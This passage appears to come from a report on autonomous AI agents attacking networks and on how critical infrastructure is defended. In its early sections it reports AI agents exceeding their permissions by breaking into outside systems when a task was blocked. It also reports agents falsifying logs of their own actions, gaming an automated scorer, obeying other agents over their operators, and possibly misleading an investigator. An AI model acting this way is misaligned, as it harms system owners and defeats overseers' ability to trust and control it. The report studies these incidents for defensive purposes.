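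These intrusions occurred in only six of Anthropic's 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs never put the model in a situation like the one Mythos 5 faced. When Anthropic recreated that situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time. The overall frequency therefore depends mostly on how often agents encounter both a blocked task and an open route to someone else's system, which will happen more often as companies give agents longer jobs.

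Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. The Medicare breach gives some reason to doubt this, because that agent had an ordinary task. However, it was another company's model and ran without the usual safeguards, which can make a large difference. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and supporting software of its public coding product made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym.

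### Did any model have a goal of its own?

If the model had a goal of its own, it would do things that didn't help with the task, such as continuing after the task was over or resisting being stopped. Anthropic found no sign of such a goal in its incidents.

Deception can serve an assigned task, so it is not good evidence either way. The agent in AISI's test deceived people to get its code accepted. Many of the Hugging Face agents aimed to falsify the records of their own actions, and at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 that METR examined did so in small experiments. Wherever METR found reasoning about this, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

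It is also hard to explain why some of the Hugging Face agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own task so that others could learn from the result, sometimes after other agents had pressed them to honour a promise. These agents had moved from the task OpenAI gave them to a joint project that no person had assigned. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate, and METR notes that the agents may have taken requests from one another as instructions. For an operator, this is nearly as troubling as a model with a secret aim, because an agent that starts with a harmless task can pick up a harmful one from other agents.

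OpenAI says the agents undertook the project to find solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out the secret values that would prove success, but they feared the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting the values they had.

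All four sets of incidents can be explained without a hidden goal, but the investigators could have missed one. METR had too much material to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. Anthropic was examining incidents involving its own products, and METR's independent review of those incidents was still to come.

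### Why almost any goal can make access useful

Long before these incidents, Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals, even without malice or a wish for power. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for curing a disease, winning at chess or passing a test, because they give an agent more plans to choose from without ruling any out. An agent also has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't then finish its work.

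Whether an agent should take a particular resource depends on the cost. Let *p*₀ be its chance of success without breaking in, *p*₁ its chance if it breaks in, and *c* the price it puts on doing so, including the risk of getting caught and any respect for other people's property. Breaking in pays when:

*p*₁ − *p*₀ > *c*

Suppose *c*, the penalty the agent assigns to breaking in, is 0.05. The agent has no reason to break in if doing so raises its chance of success on an easy task from 95 to 97 per cent, but it does if the task is impossible by legitimate means and breaking in offers a 10 per cent chance. If the argument is right, intrusions will cluster around tasks that are impossible by legitimate means, as they did on ExploitGym. The argument's weak point is that an agent with a high enough *c* will never break in, whatever its goal.

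Several of the incidents fit the argument well. Mythos 5 tried to publish a package, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number, although nobody had mentioned money. The Hugging Face agents collected credentials, internet access and administrator rights that they could share across many tasks.

Other evidence fits the general argument less well. Most of these agents had orders to hack something, so they would have searched for access even if it were false. The Medicare breach is a better test, but it is a single case, and little is public about the agent's reasoning. Mythos 5 looked for money only briefly. It had no use for more than its next step required, and it later found a free email service instead.

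The incidents don't support the prediction that agents will resist being switched off. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its own task, and some Hugging Face agents ended their runs early for the good of the group. An agent has little reason to keep itself running if others can achieve the result it values.

The incidents don't show whether the agents sought access because they had worked out that it would be useful or because training had rewarded the habit. In either case, the agents would behave much the same on tasks like those in training. But a habit should be easier to train away, because a capable planner could rediscover the advantage of breaking in whenever a new task made it useful.

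### How far this is from an attack on infrastructure

None of these incidents was a sustained campaign by a model to disable infrastructure. No agent is known to have reached an industrial control system or tried to cause an outage. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days and mostly subsided early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same time for reasons METR could not determine. OpenAI and AISI could still switch their agents off, so none had become what the HACCA report calls a threat actor.

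The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence yet from a real network for the earlier links in the chain. Without human direction, the agents found unknown flaws, gained entry, extended their access and changed their methods when something failed. They also forged a login token, as Storm-0558 had done on a larger scale against Microsoft. This partly supports the fifth claim, which concerns reaching a system that verifies identities. The agents worked as a group, and METR believes that even a long-running single agent could not have matched some of their work. The participants included GPT-5.6 Sol, which never completed AISI's hardest range.

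Nothing here supports the sixth claim, serious harm, and these agents had no reason to cause any. Shutting down a power station would not have improved an agent's score. Such an agent is more likely to disrupt a utility by accident. When the Medicare agent couldn't get the first Australian agency's data, it tried another agency. An agent researching electricity prices could move from a regulator's website to a power company's network in the same way. Once there, it could cause an outage without meaning to, as the agents that overloaded OpenAI's internal service did.

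## What slows or stops an autonomous attacker

In September 2026 the consulting company Booz Allen published a ranking of AI models by how well they attack a company network. On the same day it launched a defensive product and claimed that its countermeasures had cut AI attackers' success by more than 95 per cent. This is one of the few attempts to measure how a defence affects an autonomous attacker. AISI's ranges had no active defenders.

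### The Cyber Weapon Index

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes tests of nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model controlled one attacking machine and issued commands one at a time, without ready-made tools or supporting software. Half of the score measured whether the model could find flaws in two programs without the source code. One was a small program with a planted flaw, and the other was a large software library with a genuine one. The other half measured how far the model got into a company network, in seven stages from scouting to full administrator control. Booz Allen ran this part with and without a stolen employee login. It took the results from network traffic and security logs, so a model could not gain points by exaggerating.

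Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80 and Grok-4.5 scored 49. Seventeen of the 18 models got into the network and four took full control of it, but only Mythos took full control without a stolen login. AISI's models started inside their network, so these results are useful evidence for the second claim in the chain, gaining entry. Booz Allen calls its network "defended", but it describes sensors that recorded the attacks and does not mention anyone responding to them.

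The company then gave a weaker model, Claude Sonnet, a harness, a program that connects a model to tools, keeps its notes and helps it recover from failures. With the harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 had come 15th with 13 points. Booz Allen gives no score for Sonnet with the harness. If experts wrote their own methods into the harness, some of the skill was theirs. Even so, a defender who prepares only for the top-ranked models will underestimate the others. Booz Allen has not tested Chinese or open-weight models with a good harness, though it suspects that fully capable combinations already exist.

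Some of the published numbers are hard to reconcile. Eight models scored zero for finding flaws, although the report states that models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted one. It also states that nine leading models all scored zero on the genuine flaw, then that Anthropic's leading models identified it. In Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), an October update covering 30 models, Claude Opus 5 took full control of the network in every attempt, with and without a login. Yet the highest American score for the network half was 86, so the scores must depend on something besides reaching the goal. These inconsistencies don't cast much doubt on the main finding that a model can take over a network from outside, but small differences between models' scores mean little.

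By October, three models could complete the whole intrusion. Booz Allen had predicted in September that most of the original 18 would reach that level within six months.

### What the 95 per cent figure measures

In *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries*, Sant-Miller describes countermeasures that use decoys such as false credentials, fake services and planted files. Honest staff have no reason to touch a decoy, so decoys raise far fewer false alarms than systems that look for unusual logins. Some decoys only waste the attacker's time or mislead it. In the strongest version, touching a decoy could also trigger existing security controls, which began to contain the attacker within seconds.

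Booz Allen gave its AI attackers two hours to gain control or steal data. The strongest version of its decoy defence cut their success by more than 95 per cent compared with a network that had no decoys. The company does not publish the success rates, so this could be a fall from 60 per cent to 3, or from 20 per cent to 1. It also does not name the models or give the number of runs. The number of runs matters because it takes about 100 with no successes to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attacker succeeds less than 3 per cent of the time. Reporting only the best of several versions also makes the defence look more effective.

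A test's time limit matters just as much. On AISI's Zero Energy range, even the fastest successful run took over five hours. Suppose an attack takes 90 minutes without decoys and three hours with them. In a two-hour test, decoys would cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero, although every attack would have succeeded given another hour. A delay is valuable if someone uses the time to remove the intruder. At a waterworks that is unstaffed at night, it may only postpone the damage, unless the system isolates the intruder automatically.

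Booz Allen (2026), which sells the product, wants the government to set binding deadlines for infrastructure operators to prove they can withstand AI attacks. That may be good policy, but it would also create work for firms like Booz Allen. The Next Web notes that nobody has independently verified the figure.

To replicate the result, a team that does not sell the product would need the network and decoys, or enough detail to rebuild them. It would have to publish the outcome of every run and let attacks continue for days. The attackers should use good harnesses and the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, which was missing from the September ranking. Some of them should be told that the network contains decoys. A separate trial on a working network would show how often the system isolates a legitimate user, an error that could stop production at a plant.

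### Defences for each link in the chain

| Claim | Defence | Effect on a more capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finds a weakness | Fewer exposed systems, fast repair | Removes known openings, but others may remain |
| 2. Gains entry | Phishing-resistant login | Stops most password theft, but not software exploits |
| 3. Extends its access | Separation of IT from OT, narrow access rights | Slows the attacker unless the barrier itself has a flaw |
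| 4. Adapts when blocked | Decoys, alarms, automatic isolation | Weaker if the attacker can recognise decoys |
| 5. Reaches controllers or identity systems | One-way links, separate accounts for the plant | A one-way link still blocks commands from outside |
| 6. Causes serious harm | Independent safety systems, manual operation, rehearsed recovery | Still limit the damage if they don't depend on the compromised network |
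| 7. Acts without human direction | Developers' training, monitoring and account bans | Little effect on open-weight models |

Taking a controller off the internet is often the cheapest of these measures, and it protects the controller from direct attack even if its software has many vulnerabilities. The attacker then has to find another machine that can reach it. After CISA's November alert about AI-run attacks, Industrial Cyber Brief's *CISA warns AI hacking frameworks are speeding up attacks* (2026) advised infrastructure operators to review remote access and exposed services before their next maintenance window.

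Fast repair is harder. Verizon reported in 2024 that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were already using, but that attackers began exploiting newly disclosed flaws after an average of five days.

CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* directs operators to advice on phishing-resistant login and on dividing networks. A phishing-resistant login is tied to the real website's address, so a response that an agent captures on even a perfect copy of the login page will not work on the real one. Being more persuasive does not help the agent get past this protection, but the agent may still persuade a help desk to reset an engineer's account.

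Dividing a network limits what an intruder can do after getting in. Drawing on incidents at industrial companies, SANS reports that attackers moved quickly from entry to impact on undivided networks, while the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" on well-designed ones. SANS sells security training, but it attributes the difference to network structure rather than staffing or tools.

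A firewall is software, so an agent that finds zero-days may get through it. A one-way hardware link carries data out of the plant but has no path back in, so an attacker who takes over an office computer can't send commands through it. Engineers can't use the link for remote control or repairs either. Updates have to enter by another route, such as a memory stick, which an attacker may also use.

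### Defences that survive an informed attacker

Many industrial plants have relied on attackers not understanding their equipment, and that protection is disappearing. *OT/ICS Report* (Sivesind, 2026) summarises findings by Dragos that human intruders were already mapping the physical control loops of infrastructure in 2025. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, Alspach (2026) reports security experts' view that AI makes specialised industrial systems easier to attack, though it also gives defenders new ways to protect them. A useful test for plants is the one that the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed for ciphers, which is that they should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key.

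Decoys can pass Kerckhoffs's test if the attacker knows they exist but not which machines are decoys. Suppose a network has 20 real machines and 20 decoys, and an agent has to use five real machines to reach its goal. If it chooses at random, its first five choices will all be real only about 2 per cent of the time. If it can recognise and avoid 18 of the decoys, the chance rises to 59 per cent. Decoys that stop today's models may therefore fail against better ones, and defenders will have to keep testing and moving the decoys.

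Mechanical safeguards and manual control are more durable because they work the same way however clever the intruder is. Cutting a plant off from outside networks has an extra advantage against AI, because an agent inside usually loses contact with the model that does its reasoning. Only the programs it has already written remain, and these can still do damage but cannot use the model to adapt.

Manual operation is reliable only as long as staff can keep it up. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS survey in which only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain it for more than 48 hours. The towns attacked in July needed it only for hours, but repeated attacks could require it for weeks.

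American official advice now allows for such failures. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, which its industrial security lead, Matthew Rogers, describes in DataBreachToday's *CISA Urges OT Operators to Plan for Worst Case Scenarios* (2026) as being about what to do when cybersecurity fails. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that, in a conflict, telecommunications, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and intruders will have some access to the control network. In July, CISA and ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, published guidance on isolating vital OT and told operators to test and invest in their isolation plans.

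Isolation can fail if the plant depends on the office network in ways nobody has noticed. The plant's computers may check passwords against the company directory, for example, or get the time from an office server. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* therefore tells water operators to map every connection, remove the dependencies that would break isolation, rehearse cutting links in stages and keep a paper copy of the plan. CI Fortify is not binding, but in a note to clients, *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident.

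### How defenders use AI

Defenders can run an AI attacker against their own systems before anyone else does. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a copy of the institute's research platform. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data. AISI assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's work.

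The engineers tried three methods. Asking a model to review the source code took the least effort to set up and produced the most serious-looking reports. But many of the reported problems were harmless or deliberate, and senior engineers spent so long sorting them that this method took the most work overall. The other two methods tested suspected flaws on the running system, one with an autonomous agent and the other with a researcher who approved each action. Both found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150, and all the models together cost less than £1,000. AISI has fixed the problem.

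The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial system flagged none of the agent's activity. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other identities. A small organisation that has bought a standard alarm system may therefore have much less protection than it thinks.

AI can also repair what it finds. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 86 per cent of the flaws the organisers planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 68 per cent, at an average cost of $152 per task. But patching a program is only the first step in repairing a plant, and operators should be cautious about letting AI act on live equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns that a model of an industrial process can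 become less accurate over time and that AI can lead staff to bypass safety procedures. Claude broke a working controller in Forescout's laboratory, which an agent can't do if it tests only a copy of the plant.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders start with maps, logs and passwords that an intruder must discover, and they can test a system for weeks without hiding. They can also repair flaws before an attacker finds them. Booz Allen expects attackers to gain more from AI at first, but thinks the advantage will start to shift back to defenders within one to two years. Its forecast applies to organisations that adopt AI quickly and reorganise around it.

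Many organisations can't use these advantages. Booz Allen's *Rewiring Cyber for AI Speed* acknowledges that organisations often know too little about their own systems. Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools better than defenders can. An attacking agent that fails nine times out of ten may still get in, but a defensive agent that makes one wrong change in ten would be intolerable in a power station. Small utilities are in the worst position. According to Geller, rural water systems usually have no security experts on staff and face severe funding shortages.

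The disagreement is mostly about whether defenders can act on the weaknesses AI finds. If a scan finds 40 weaknesses and a plant can repair ten at each yearly stoppage, the repairs will take four stoppages, and an attacker with the same AI can look for the unrepaired ones in the meantime. A bank with engineers on call might finish in a week. AI could therefore make banks safer and waterworks less safe. A small plant gains more from changes that deal with many weaknesses at once, such as a firewall rule that blocks access to all 40, than from repairing them one by one.

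### Access limits and the four layers of defence

The report that introduced the term HACCA sorts countermeasures into four layers: delay, defend, detect and disrupt. Delay means keeping the most dangerous AI systems out of attackers' hands for as long as possible. Because the files of a leading model can fill a terabyte or more, a cap on outgoing data can slow a thief. At ten gigabytes a day, one terabyte would take 100 days to steal. Defend means strengthening likely targets, detect means noticing agents at work, and disrupt means cutting off their accounts, money or computing power. Delay gives targets time to improve their defenses, and detection shows which agents to disrupt. According to the report, however, many of the measures are untested, especially against attackers this capable.

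*Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, by Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues, proposes ways to strengthen detection. Legitimate agents would carry digital identification when they contact infrastructure operators. Criminals would not join the scheme, but operators could treat agents without identification as suspicious if they could tell agents apart from people and ordinary software. The paper also proposes decoys built for AI, automatic sorting of alarms, and an exchange through which AI and cloud companies would warn one another. The exchange could help because each company may see only part of an attack that moves between providers.

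Developers of closed models can delay and disrupt attacks through refusals, vetting and account bans. Booz Allen found in October that every leading American provider it tested restricted autonomous attacks. But the restrictions are uneven. In the September tests, OpenAI's general model refused a task that required stealth, while a version tuned for security work carried it out. That may be reasonable if only vetted defenders can use the security version. Models that refused to attack still helped find software flaws, and attackers can use that research too.

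None of these limits work on an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. In Booz Allen's October update, GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 70 for carrying out an attack, compared with 47 for the best Chinese model in September and 86 for the best American one. Access limits therefore delay attackers only by the usual lag of four to seven months.

For less demanding attacks, the delay may already be over. Lawfare describes an apparently unskilled attacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague requests and let Claude fill in the gaps, and argues that a locally run Qwen 3.6 could now do as well. A version of Qwen 3.6 did poorly in Booz Allen's tests, coming 17th of 18 with nine points, but it was tested without a harness, and Sonnet's improvement suggests that a harness could make up much of the difference.

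Access limits are still worth having because they stop careless criminals, leave a record of misuse and give defenders the best models first. But a few months' delay does not help a utility that has no staff to improve its defenses in that time.

### Help for small utilities in 2026

Three programmes began offering American utilities free help in the months after the July attacks on water systems. The National Rural Water Association and the hacker group DEF CON Franklin launched one of them, the Water Watch Center, in August. It pays security companies to monitor and advise rural utilities, and more than 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*). The center depends on charitable grants, and its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will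 pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

In October, Accenture, Dragos and SANS committed $10 million to a foundation for small water, electricity and gas utilities. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, reports that it will give up to 500 of them security tools, installation and training. Any utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, which the companies say covers 97 per cent of utilities. The budget is $20,000 for each of the first 500. At that rate, helping all of the country's more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems would cost over $3 billion. The training matters because a utility gains little from an alarm that its staff can't interpret.

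The federal government is running a six-month trial in Texas called Project Watershed 250, which began on 31 August 2026 and should finish around the end of February 2027. Sabin (2026), in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems*, reports that companies including Microsoft, Google and Dragos are providing free security and AI tools, with CISA and the Environmental Protection Agency as partners. Officials will use the lessons to plan a possible expansion to other states.
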